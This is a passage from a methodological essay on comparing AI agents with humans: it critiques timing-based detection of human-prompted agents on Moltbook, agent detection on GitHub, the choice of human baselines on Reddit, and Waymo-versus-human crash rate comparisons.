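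This alone doesn't push an agent's long-run score above 1.0, but a change of schedule can. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval in its instructions from four hours to 30 minutes, and Li's analysis doesn't account for this change. With no human involved, an agent that posted every four hours for nine days and then every 30 minutes for five days would have 54 long gaps and 240 short ones. The average gap would be 1.14 hours and the standard deviation 1.36 hours, giving a score of about 1.19.

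The outage has a similar effect. It left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing this one. Based on the times in Li's methods, the gap was about 68 hours rather than 44.

| Posting pattern, with no human involved | Score | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| At every heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
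| At half of heartbeats, at random | 0.71 | In between |
| At one heartbeat in ten, at random | 0.95 | In between |
| Every 4 hours for nine days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.19 | Human-influenced |
| Every 4 hours for 14 days, except for a 68-hour outage | 1.56 | Human-influenced |
| The change of schedule and the outage together | 3.46 | Human-influenced |

With a 44-hour outage, the last figure would be 2.40. Either way, Li would put this agent in the most irregular group, as "strongly suggestive of human prompting", even though it missed heartbeats only while the site was down.

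This also suggests a dull explanation for the 87.7%. Accounts that came back soon after the restart would tend to have high scores whoever was running them, because the outage is in their records. (Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 2 February, when the site was offline by Li's account.)

Real accounts can also be both irregular and obviously automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of their 40-day dataset, and classified 99 of them as irregular. Their median gaps were below four minutes, and the busiest account produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person typing. These accounts post in rapid bursts separated by long silences, which gives a high coefficient of variation. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments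 as well as posts and set their threshold at 0.7, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they are still good evidence against treating irregular timing as a sign of human control.

Even if one accepts the scores, the tracing of the six themes has further problems. Only four of the first authors had a score. The chance that four randomly chosen scored accounts would all fall outside the autonomous 15.3% is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, so the finding that no theme began with an autonomous account could easily be due to chance. The keywords are also loose. "Awareness" and "existence" count as talk of consciousness, and the post that Li identifies as the start of that theme was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks the post's sophistication suggests careful human composition, but a language model can easily write such a post.

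The rule for the verdicts also changed between versions. In the first version, only the first author's score could make a theme human-seeded, and hostility to humans was classified as mixed. In the second, Li added the decline after the restart as a criterion, and that verdict changed. But a theme can decline simply because interest in it fades. More than 37,000 new accounts also began posting in the last days of Li's data, so a theme's share of posts could fall even if everyone promoting it continued to do so.

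None of this shows that Crustafarianism arose without human help. The founding post, which announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", may well have been a joke, and we can't determine from the timing scores whether an operator or a model came up with it.

Timing is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether several accounts are under common control. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents seem unlikely to do this. Li attributes the operation to a single human controller but concedes that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could point to several operators. In the following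 days, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%. Presumably a person decided to flood the forum and a script posted the comments, so even this activity cannot be attributed simply to a human or an agent.

Researchers might make better use of the heartbeat by testing whether the gaps between posts are close to whole multiples of its interval. With a four-hour heartbeat, an agent that posts at random heartbeats leaves gaps of 4, 8 or 12 hours. These gaps have a high coefficient of variation but an obvious rhythm, while a person's prompts would fall at any time. Researchers would have to allow for changed settings and for the time an agent takes to write, and they would still miss an operator who dictates what the agent posts at its next heartbeat.

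In fairness to Li, the paper came out within about two weeks of the events, and Li warns in the author's note that errors may remain. Li, the only human author, also reports relying extensively on Claude Code and Cursor to collect the data, run the statistics and draw the figures. The paper therefore mixes human and agent work, roughly as a modern software project does.

### Finding agents on GitHub

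On GitHub, researchers have the reverse task of finding agents among accounts that mostly belong to people. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, distinguish four kinds of trace, most of them in commits, the individual saved changes that make up a project's history:

- a bot account, under which an agent such as OpenHands commits its own work
- a standard phrase in the message that describes the change, such as "Generated by Replit"
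- a tag on the developer's name, such as "(aider)" for the agent Aider
- a configuration file in the project, such as .cursorrules, which may be the only sign that somebody there uses an agent

A study that looks for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in an October 2025 snapshot of public code. Searching only for its bot account finds 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In a December 2024 snapshot, only four projects had an Aider configuration file, but 355 developers had made 25,215 commits with Aider's tag on their names. Cursor's configuration file appeared in 28,909 projects, but no commits carried its mark.

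Khosravani and Mockus also compared their data with AIDev, the dataset of agent pull requests. Codex accounts for the most pull requests of any agent but barely appears in commits, whereas Claude Code accounts for the most commits in their latest data but barely appears in pull requests. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters they found through commits. Agents found in pull requests mostly build features, while those found in commits mostly do maintenance. The AIDev finding that agents take on more new features than humans do may therefore partly reflect the dataset's reliance on pull requests.

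Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for 63 agents in 128,018 GitHub projects, using 196 rules about files, authors, branch names and labels. To avoid mistaking humans for agents, they left out ambiguous signs. For example, Aider's website recommends putting instructions for the agent in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but they didn't count this file because many projects have one for human contributors. After flagging the agents' commits, they removed those of ordinary bots, such as the ones that update software libraries. They then classified the remaining commits as human-authored, as AIDev does with whatever its search leaves over.

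Two of the researchers then checked about 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged pull requests by hand. They found eight clear errors among the commits and one among the pull requests, so a in the dilution formula is around 0.02 or less. The "agent" label is therefore quite reliable as a sign that an agent took part. It is a weaker guide to how much the agent did, because GitHub can squash a pull request's commits into one, and the agent may have done only part of the work in that combined commit.

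But checking flagged cases does not help estimate b, the share of agent work in the human group. Robbes and colleagues point out that developers can turn off Claude Code's credit line in its settings file and change the prefix that Codex puts on branch names. Khosravani and Mockus treat their totals as a lower bound because nobody knows how many agent commits leave no trace.

The size of b depends on both agents' share of the work and the quality of detection. Suppose researchers catch 60% of agents' changes and never mistake a human's change for an agent's. The table shows how b changes as agents do more of the work (the numbers are again invented).

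| Agents' share of all changes | Agents' share of the "human" group (b) | Share of the true gap that remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 96% |
| 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 80% | 62% | 38% |

As more of the work labelled human involves undetected agents, a study repeated every year would show a shrinking gap between agents and humans, even if the two stayed as different as before. Researchers could easily misreport this as agents catching up. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of their projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and almost all of the Microsoft engineers in the labelling experiment described earlier used AI to write code. For recent data, "no agent detected" would be a more accurate name for the human group.

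Public data alone won't fix this, but a company could estimate b by comparing its own logs of agent use with the traces in its code to see how many uses the detectors miss. The estimate would apply only to developers who work like the company's own.

### Estimating effects when nobody knows who is who

Sometimes researchers can't label individual accounts but know roughly how likely each one is to be human. Overman and colleagues show that this can be enough to estimate how a change to a platform affects its human users. They assume a classifier has given every account a probability of being human. A probability of 0.8 doesn't establish whether a particular account is human, but among a thousand such accounts, about 800 will be.

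The method compares groups with different proportions of humans. If a change has an average effect of E(human) on people and E(AI) on AI accounts, then in a group where a share q is human, the average effect is:

q × E(human) + (1 − q) × E(AI)

Two groups with different values of q give two equations, which is enough to solve for both effects. The full method also models how accounts influence one another over time, which requires groups that differ both in how much of the change they received and in how many humans they contain. The researcher then uses the fitted model to predict how humans would behave if everyone received the change and if nobody did.

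Overman and colleagues tried this in a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half "humans" and half bots. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played all of them, with instructions that made the "humans" optimistic and the bots jaded. The intervention replaced one of the four threads in a user's feed with a success story about a couple who had met on the site. The researchers then measured how many of the four items the user liked or replied to.

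The success story raised engagement by 0.505 among humans and lowered it by 0.418 among bots. The average effect across all accounts was only 0.043, so a platform that ignored the difference would have concluded that the story had almost no effect. Ignoring the influence of accounts on one another, the effect would be +0.32 in a group that is 80% human and −0.23 in one that is 20% human. Extending a straight line through those two points to 100% human gives +0.505, the effect among humans alone. With a classifier that mislabeled about 2% of accounts, the full method's estimates were off by 0.037 on average. Standard methods that don't separate humans from bots gave estimates near zero.

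This test was easy for the method because the users were simulated, the classifier was good, and the platform assigned the success story at random. The method assumes random assignment, so it can't be applied unmodified to records where people chose for themselves. It also assumes that the probabilities are right on average within each group, and that humans in the mostly-AI groups respond like humans elsewhere. The last assumption is much the same as the one in the dilution formula, and it would fail in the same way if people mistaken for bots were unusual.

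With trustworthy probabilities for each account, a researcher could use the same arithmetic to estimate how agents and humans differ in ordinary behavior, such as how often they mention religion. Li's timing scores are not probabilities, because Li did not know how any account's operator had behaved. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents a person has prompted. They could register a few hundred agents, leave some alone, prompt the others by hand, and measure how often each timing pattern occurs in each group.

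## Choosing the human baseline

Even after labelling every agent correctly, a researcher still has to decide which humans to compare them with. Some studies of Moltbook have no human comparison. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* acknowledges the lack of one as the biggest obstacle to generalizing from its results, because they could be specific to agents or true of anyone who discusses AI news. It suggests applying the same coding scheme to a similar sample from r/MachineLearning, a Reddit community.

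There are five common kinds of human baseline, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Human baseline | What it holds fixed | What it leaves mixed up with being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A figure from older literature | Often only the name of the measure | Definitions, sampling, platform, period |
| A human platform sampled at the same time | The measure, current events | Platform design and age, AI-written text in the human sample |
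| A human platform at the same age | The measure, time since launch | Platform design, historical period |
| Humans and agents on the same platform | Site design, rules, period | Who takes which tasks or threads, agents' influence on the humans |
| The same conversation with the participants replaced | The topic and everything written before the replacement | The choice of model and instructions, the artificial setting |

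The order is only a rough guide, since a careless simulation can be less informative than a careful comparison of two websites.

### Borrowed figures: the case of reciprocity

The easiest way to get a human baseline is to take a figure from earlier research. Several studies have done this to argue that agents on Moltbook broadcast rather than converse. They compare agents with humans on reciprocity, the share of links in a network that run in both directions.

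| | What makes a link on Moltbook | Moltbook figure | Human figure | What the human figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | A comment on another agent's post | 1.09% | 20–30% | Unclear |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | An interaction with another agent | 3.3% | 22% | Follows on Twitter |
| | | | 30–60% | Interactions on Reddit, or in online communities generally |
| Holtz | A reply to another agent's post or comment | 19.7% | 30–70% | Ties in some online social networks |

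The 22% is the share of Twitter follower relationships that were mutual in a 2010 study by Kwak and colleagues. Following someone is a standing subscription that takes one click, so mutual following is a poor guide to how often people answer each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kumar and colleagues for the 30–60%. They describe the range as Reddit's in one passage and as typical of human online communities in another. Li's 20–30% has the oddest sources, a 2007 measurement of online social networks and a 1992 paper on brain size and group size in primates.

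Zerhoudi and colleagues separately counted how often post authors return to comment in their own threads, and found that they did so in 8.6% of threads on Moltbook. They compare this with 30–40% on Reddit, a figure that also comes from another source.

Reciprocity varies widely between human networks, so no single level can serve as the human baseline. *Reciprocity in Social Networks with Capacity Constraints* (2014) lists networks with values from 0% for the file-sharing system Gnutella to 90% for the technology forum Slashdot. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow had low reciprocity for a social network, perhaps because experts answer novices more than the reverse. Reciprocity can vary just as much within one site. *Structure and Time-Evolution of an Internet Dating Community* found a reciprocity of about 0.4 for messages, whereas friendships had a reciprocity of 1 and "flirts" 0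 by definition.

The definition matters on Moltbook too, where Holtz's figure is 18 times Li's. Suppose agent B posts, agent A comments, and B answers underneath. Holtz would count this as a mutual link, but Li would only if B also commented on one of A's posts. Holtz's data contain roughly 8,000 replies to comments and 6,899 mutual pairs, so this rule alone could account for much of the difference. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, used only top-level comments, at most 100 per post, and found a reciprocity of 1.0% over twelve days. When they built a separate network for each day, the median reciprocity was about 0.5%, presumably because an agent had less than a day to return a comment.

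Missing data also lower measured reciprocity. If a crawl captures each link with probability s, it captures both directions of a mutual pair with probability s², so measured reciprocity is about s times the true value. Li had 11.6% of the comments posted in the period, and 39% of those had no author name. If Li's network had contained a random 11.6% of all links, a true reciprocity of 9.4% would have been measured as 1.09%. The true figure could easily be several times the published one, but 9.4% isn't a corrected estimate because Li's sample wasn't random.

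Even the formula varies. Let M be the number of pairs linked in both directions and S the number linked in one direction only. Researchers may count links or pairs:

reciprocity by links = 2M / (2M + S)

reciprocity by pairs = M / (M + S)

Li found 371 mutual pairs among 68,207 links and measured reciprocity as the share of links that are returned, which is 2 × 371 / 68,207, or 1.09%. The share of connected pairs that are mutual would be 0.55%. The dating study used this second measure, so its 0.4 for messages would be 0.57 by Li's formula.

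Depending on which published figures are compared, agents can appear about as reciprocal as humans (19.7% against 20%) or 64 times less so (1.09% against 70%). Most of the Moltbook figures are low, and agents there may well converse less than people do. But we won't know the size of the gap until somebody computes both rates with the same definition, time window and coverage.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a network of 161,320 links among 17,417 agents with human network statistics taken from six publications dated 2006 to 2017, one of which treats Wikipedias as networks. Moltbook had about as many links as a human network of its size would have, but much more clustering, meaning that agents linked to the same agent were often linked to each other. Clustering has two common definitions, and a borrowed human value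 is useful only if it follows the same definition as the agent value. In Holtz's data, the average over individual agents was 0.470, while the figure for the network as a whole was 0.043.

Hou and Ji also used a baseline without humans. They shuffled the links at random while keeping the number that each agent sent and received, then compared the real network with the shuffled ones. The real network was still more clustered, so the unequal activity of agents doesn't explain the clustering. This is a sound test of that explanation, but it can't show whether humans would have clustered in the same way. Hou and Ji also warn that some of the patterns may come from operators' prompts or the design of the platform.

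### Measuring Reddit the same way

A better approach is to collect human data and run the same analysis on both platforms, as *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) does for matched communities on Moltbook and Reddit. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this to study public correction in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*. They looked for challenges, meaning replies that dispute an earlier comment with phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong", and checked whether the challenged author came back and whether anyone attempted a repair by clarifying, conceding the point or supplying evidence.

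One comparison of Moltbook with Reddit used only communities that had enough replies to comments and a plausible Reddit counterpart. It also excluded any Moltbook community where five authors had written more than half of those replies, because the results would describe those five accounts. This ruled out the technology community, where five agents had written 78.5% of the replies to comments and one had written 35.6%. In the five communities that remained, the top five authors had written at most 41.6%.

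| Moltbook and Reddit communities | Type of match | Comments that answer another comment: Moltbook | Reddit | Challenged author returns: Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| philosophy, philosophy | Exact | 6.9% | 75.6% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| todayilearned, todayilearned | Exact | 4.4% | 75.8% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| ponderings, Showerthoughts | Concept | 5.1% | 48.1% | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| ai, science | Topic | 7.7% | 71.4% | 1.1% | 32.0% |
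| builds, buildapc | Topic | 7.8% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 51.4% |
| Average | | 6.4% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 40.9% |

Some of these matches are loose. On r/buildapc, for example, people ask for help assembling computers, so they have a practical reason to come back and answer questions. But the gap in author returns doesn't depend much on the quality of the match. It is 49 and 34 percentage points in the exact pairs, 34 in the concept pair, and 31 and about 50 in the topic pairs. A poor choice of subreddit is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

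The phrases identified challenges less reliably on Moltbook than on Reddit. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the episodes, it classified 22% of those on Moltbook and 66% of those on Reddit as real challenges. Before correction, 58.8% of the Reddit episodes and 1.8% of the Moltbook episodes received a reply, a ratio of about 33. Dividing each rate by the share of real challenges gives roughly 89% and 8%, which reduces the ratio to about 11 but widens the absolute gap. This correction seems to assume that nobody replied to the false positives, which is doubtful on Reddit, where most comments are part of an exchange.

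Zhang and colleagues matched challenges with ordinary replies at a similar depth in the same Reddit thread. People who were challenged returned only 6.1 percentage points more often than people who received an ordinary reply. Most of the difference between the platforms thus seems to arise because people on Reddit keep replying to each other, whether or not anyone disputes what they wrote.

Reddit's communities were also older. By 2018 they had regular members and established customs, while the Moltbook data cover three weeks after the launch. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first six months of each subreddit. The Reddit rates were still at least ten times as high as those on Moltbook, so the age of the communities can't be the main explanation for the difference.

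### Early Reddit as a baseline

In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) designed their study around platform age, comparing Moltbook from 28 January to 31 July 2026 with Reddit from 23 January to 26 July 2008. They chose 2008 because Reddit first allowed users to create their own communities that January, whereas Moltbook's agents could do so from the start. The Moltbook sample has about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 agents, and the Reddit sample has 1.1 million posts and 3.1 million comments by 121,999 users.

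To compare topics, they used a language model to turn post titles and community names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each community with at least 50 posts, they averaged the embeddings of up to 200 titles.

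| | Reddit, 2008 | Moltbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between communities | 0.662 | 0.615 |
| Average distance between a community's posts and its name | 0.461 | 0.552 |
| Similarity of communities with overlapping members | 0.609 | 0.426 |
| The same similarity after shuffling the communities' content | 0.344 | 0.347 |

Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's, and their posts had less to do with the communities' names. The difference in distance between communities is small (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.072), while the mismatch between posts and names is larger and grew over time. The last two rows show the clearest contrast. People on Reddit tended to join communities on related subjects, so communities that shared members were much more similar than expected by chance. On Moltbook, this excess similarity was less than a third as large.

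Di Ciocco and colleagues also recorded who had commented on whose posts and counted how often each pattern of links among three users occurred. One user commenting on two others who didn't comment back was more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Patterns with mutual links or chains of comments were more common on Reddit. This is better evidence of weak reciprocity on Moltbook than the borrowed percentages, because the researchers applied the same definition to both platforms.

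Matching the platforms on the time since users could create communities doesn't put them at the same stage, however. Reddit was already more than two years old in January 2008 and grew throughout the period, while Moltbook had a burst of activity in its second week and then declined.

The two samples may also contain different kinds of posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of Moltbook posts in the first two months were transactions, mainly short pieces of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency token. These posts have formulaic titles, and nobody expects a reply to them. Only 28.0% of all posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. If transactions remained in Di Ciocco and colleagues' sample, they could explain why some Moltbook communities had almost identical titles throughout. A researcher interested in conversation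 should remove transactions before comparing the platforms.

### AI-written text among the humans

AI would have written some of the "human" comments in a Reddit sample from 2026, a problem that a sample from 2008 avoids. Zhang and colleagues limited their main Reddit sample to 2018–2021 to reduce this risk. Because they capped the amount of data they loaded, only r/philosophy covers all four years. Two of the other communities have data only from 2018, and two have data only from 2018 and 2019.

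Whether an older sample is suitable depends on the behavior being studied. People were already asking each other for sources in 2018, so the challenge study loses little by using old threads. But *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* examines how agents discuss AI events in 2026, so its human baseline has to come from the same weeks as its agent data, even if that means accepting some AI-written comments.

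Under the dilution formula from the previous section, a true gap of 4 points would appear as roughly 3.4 if AI wrote 15% of the recent human sample and those comments resembled the agents' posts on Moltbook. If they don't resemble Moltbook posts, perhaps because they come from marketers or people polishing their own drafts, the bias could go either way, as with mislabelled accounts. One check is to repeat the comparison using comments from the same subreddit before and after chatbots became common. If the two results are close, AI-written text probably isn't causing the gap, although the subreddit may also have changed for other reasons.

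### Separating agents from the platform

None of these refinements fixes the lack of overlap between Moltbook and Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues describe Reddit as working in the same way as Moltbook and write that "the main difference is the participants". The gap between the sites would be the effect of having agents instead of humans only if that were the sole difference, and Moltbook also has its own feed, customs and instruction files.

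| | On Moltbook | On Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1.2% | No data |
| Humans | No data | 40.9% |

If humans on Moltbook would also return 1.2% of the time, the platform explains the whole gap. If they would return 40.9% of the time, replacing humans with agents explains all of it. The data fit both rates, and any rate in between, equally well.

The same point can be put as an equation. Let A be 1 for an agent and 0 for a human, and let P be 1 for Moltbook and 0 for Reddit. The average outcome is then:

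E[Y] = m + αA + πP + δAP

Here m is the average for humans on Reddit, α is the effect of being an agent on Reddit, π is the effect of Moltbook on humans, and δ is any extra effect of the combination. The average for agents on Moltbook is m + α + π + δ, so the gap between the sites is α + π + δ. Because A and P are always equal in these data, we can estimate this sum but not the three effects separately. Controlling for topic, comment length or date does not separate them, because A and P remain equal within every topic, length and date. A million more posts from each site would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

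Data from other human forums would help somewhat. If people returned after a challenge at rates between 30% and 50% on every forum, 1.2% would be far outside the usual range of platform effects. The five subreddits already show this on a small scale, with rates from 32.0% to 51.4%, but they all run on Reddit's software, which shows authors the replies to their comments. Nobody knows how people would behave on a forum built like Moltbook.

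Zhang and colleagues instead ran an experiment that varied the platform and kept the models the same. They gave four language models a challenge to answer and varied whether the model could see its text, whether it received a notification, and whether it could take more than one turn. They then counted how many of the 48,000 responses contained signs of a repair.

Seeing the challenge had a large effect in all four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a repair rate of 40.9% when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it saw no text (the match with Reddit's return rate is a coincidence). A non-challenging comment of the same length on a related topic produced a rate of 7.3%, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. Notification had a smaller effect, and in one model it slightly reduced repairs. With the challenge hidden and no notification, a phrase-based test still detected signs of repair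 in 2.2–3.2% of GPT-5.4 cases, while the same test detected none on Moltbook.

This is good evidence that the models can respond to criticism when they see it. It makes an explanation based on the models' abilities much less likely, but it doesn't establish how often agents on Moltbook saw the challenges to their comments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that platform design accounts for much of the gap, though not all, and that separating the effects of the platform from those of the models would require running the same models on a platform with threads like Reddit's. That would fill in the table's cell for agents on Reddit.

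### Bringing humans and agents into one setting

The last two kinds of baseline remove the difference between websites. On GitHub, for example, agents and humans work on the same projects. People still choose which tasks to delegate to agents, but this selection is easier to correct for than a difference between platforms.

A researcher can go further by having AI agents continue a real conversation and comparing the result with what people wrote. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, November 2026) did this in simulations using Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The agents started from the opening of each discussion and added one comment at a time. Some agents were generic, while others had personas based on the age, gender, personality and writing style of real Reddit users.

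The average similarity between comments was 0.541 for the generic agents, 0.458 for those with personas and 0.225 for humans. The agents were also more positive and much less toxic than the humans. Because all three groups started from the same openings, neither the subject nor the first few comments can explain the difference. Adding personas closed about a quarter of the gap in similarity (0.083 of 0.316), so the generic agents' high similarity was partly due to how the researchers had set them up.

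Some differences remain even here. The people on Reddit chose to join these discussions, often because they had something particular to say, while the researchers told the agents to contribute. Generic agents also wrote longer and more uniform comments, which may raise measured similarity. To check whether their findings depended on using one model, the researchers looked at Moltbook, where operators use many. Discussions there were broader than those of the simulated personas but still narrower than human ones. This supports the general pattern, although the comparison with Moltbook reintroduces the difference between platforms.

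For their other study, Chakraborty and colleagues built a discussion site and ran a four-day experiment with 221 students in nine threads. Some discussions included only humans, and others also included generic agents or agents with personas.

| | Humans only | With generic agents | With persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Similarity among the humans' comments | 0.40 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.30–0.31 |

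The experiment estimates an admission effect, which is how letting agents take part affects people, not how agents differ from humans. Fewer participants went unanswered, presumably partly because agents answered them. More interestingly, the students' own comments covered a wider range of ideas when agents were present, even though the simulated agents had a narrower range than people.

When humans and agents share a platform, the agents can change the behavior of the humans they are compared with. The human baseline was 0.40 without agents but about 0.30 in mixed threads, so a researcher who had collected only the mixed threads would have used a baseline that the agents had already lowered. A human-only group on the same site avoids this problem and is worth including whenever a researcher can control who joins.

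The choice of human baseline can change the result because groups of humans also differ from each other. The Reddit users had a similarity score of 0.225, and the students in human-only threads scored 0.40. If the two studies measured similarity in the same way, these groups differ by 0.175, while the agents with personas scored only 0.058 above the students. A researcher would then report that these agents are slightly more repetitive than people if the baseline were the students, but about twice as repetitive if it were the Reddit users.

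## Aligning exposure and reporting: driverless cars

Driverless cars and human drivers use the same streets, so comparing them avoids the lack of overlap between Moltbook and Reddit. The remaining problem is to compute both crash rates in the same way. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

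Most of the work was in deciding which crashes and which miles to count.

### Defining the outcome and counting exposure

A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts vehicles, because the firm records each of its own cars that hits something or gets hit, but some studies have compared it with a human rate that counts crashes. According to *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), the national human rate is 1.8 times as high when it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If the IIHS study had counted crashes for humans, the human rate would have been about 2.3 per million miles, and Waymo's would have looked only 43% lower.

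The outcome also has to mean the same thing for both groups. Operators tow driverless cars even after minor knocks that damage a sensor, so a tow is a less reliable sign of a serious crash for these cars than for human-driven ones. In federal records, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, the share of backing crashes was about ten times as large for automated cars as for human drivers. With only tows of the other vehicle counted, no backing crashes remained on the automated side. Airbag deployment is a safer outcome to use because it depends on the force of the impact.

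The usual measure of exposure is miles driven. Federal rules require firms to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo published enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to compute a rate in their IIHS study. Waymo reports only driverless miles, so the researchers left out the 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes that happened under human supervision. Including them would have added crashes without the corresponding miles.

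The RAVE checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because miles per crash is easy to misread. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where humans drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where humans drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

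The right measure of exposure depends on the question. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the comparison, 31 had nobody inside, because a robotaxi also drives empty between passengers. A city that wants to know the number of crashes per passenger trip should include the empty miles that each trip requires. At the IIHS rates, a Waymo trip would involve as many crashes as the same trip with a human driver only if the Waymo car drove more than three times as far to serve it.

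### Equalizing the reporting threshold

Driverless-car firms and human drivers report crashes under different rules. From 2021 until June 2025, when the government raised the threshold, a federal order required firms to report incidents involving any physical contact. Police reports on human drivers generally cover crashes with an injury or damage above a threshold, which was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many drivers don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

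Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the firms' descriptions of their crashes. Merging duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with inadequate descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, or 22% of the 736.

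The result depends heavily on this judgment. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes. The published figures are enough to compute their crash rate under other thresholds.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
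| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Somebody who divided the raw federal crash reports by Waymo's miles would conclude that its cars crash far more often than people do.

The firms write the descriptions and may leave things out. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of descriptions. In 46.3% of the crashes for which the firm had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, the model answered no and the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues also checked their answers against the reports' other fields, which showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no.

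Mistakes of this size would not reverse the result. If 16% of the 308 Waymo crashes that the researchers rejected should have counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308.

There are two other ways to equalize reporting. One is to raise the human rate to include an estimate of unreported crashes, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) did in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. This works only if the unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that driverless firms report. They may not, since about 48% of Waymo's crashes in that study changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, according to the RAVE checklist. The other way is to count only crashes with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, which people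 are more likely to report. This avoids most of the guesswork but leaves far fewer crashes to compare.

### Restricting to the same places, roads and vehicles

Human crash rates vary by city and road type. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. Across 50 urban areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A national average over all roads is therefore a poor human baseline for a fleet that operates in a few cities.

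Teoh and colleagues used human data from the urban areas and years in which Waymo operated. They excluded freeways from both the human crashes and the human miles because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways at the time. They included all types of vehicle because the mileage data don't separate cars from trucks. This probably makes little difference, since passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles.

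| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure because it is based on only two crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

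The overall 68% reduction comes from comparing Waymo and human miles with different mixes of cities. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles and 43% of the human miles, while Los Angeles accounts for 10% of Waymo's miles and 41% of the human miles. Reweighting the human miles to match Waymo's mix of cities lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%, so the mismatch hardly affects the result.

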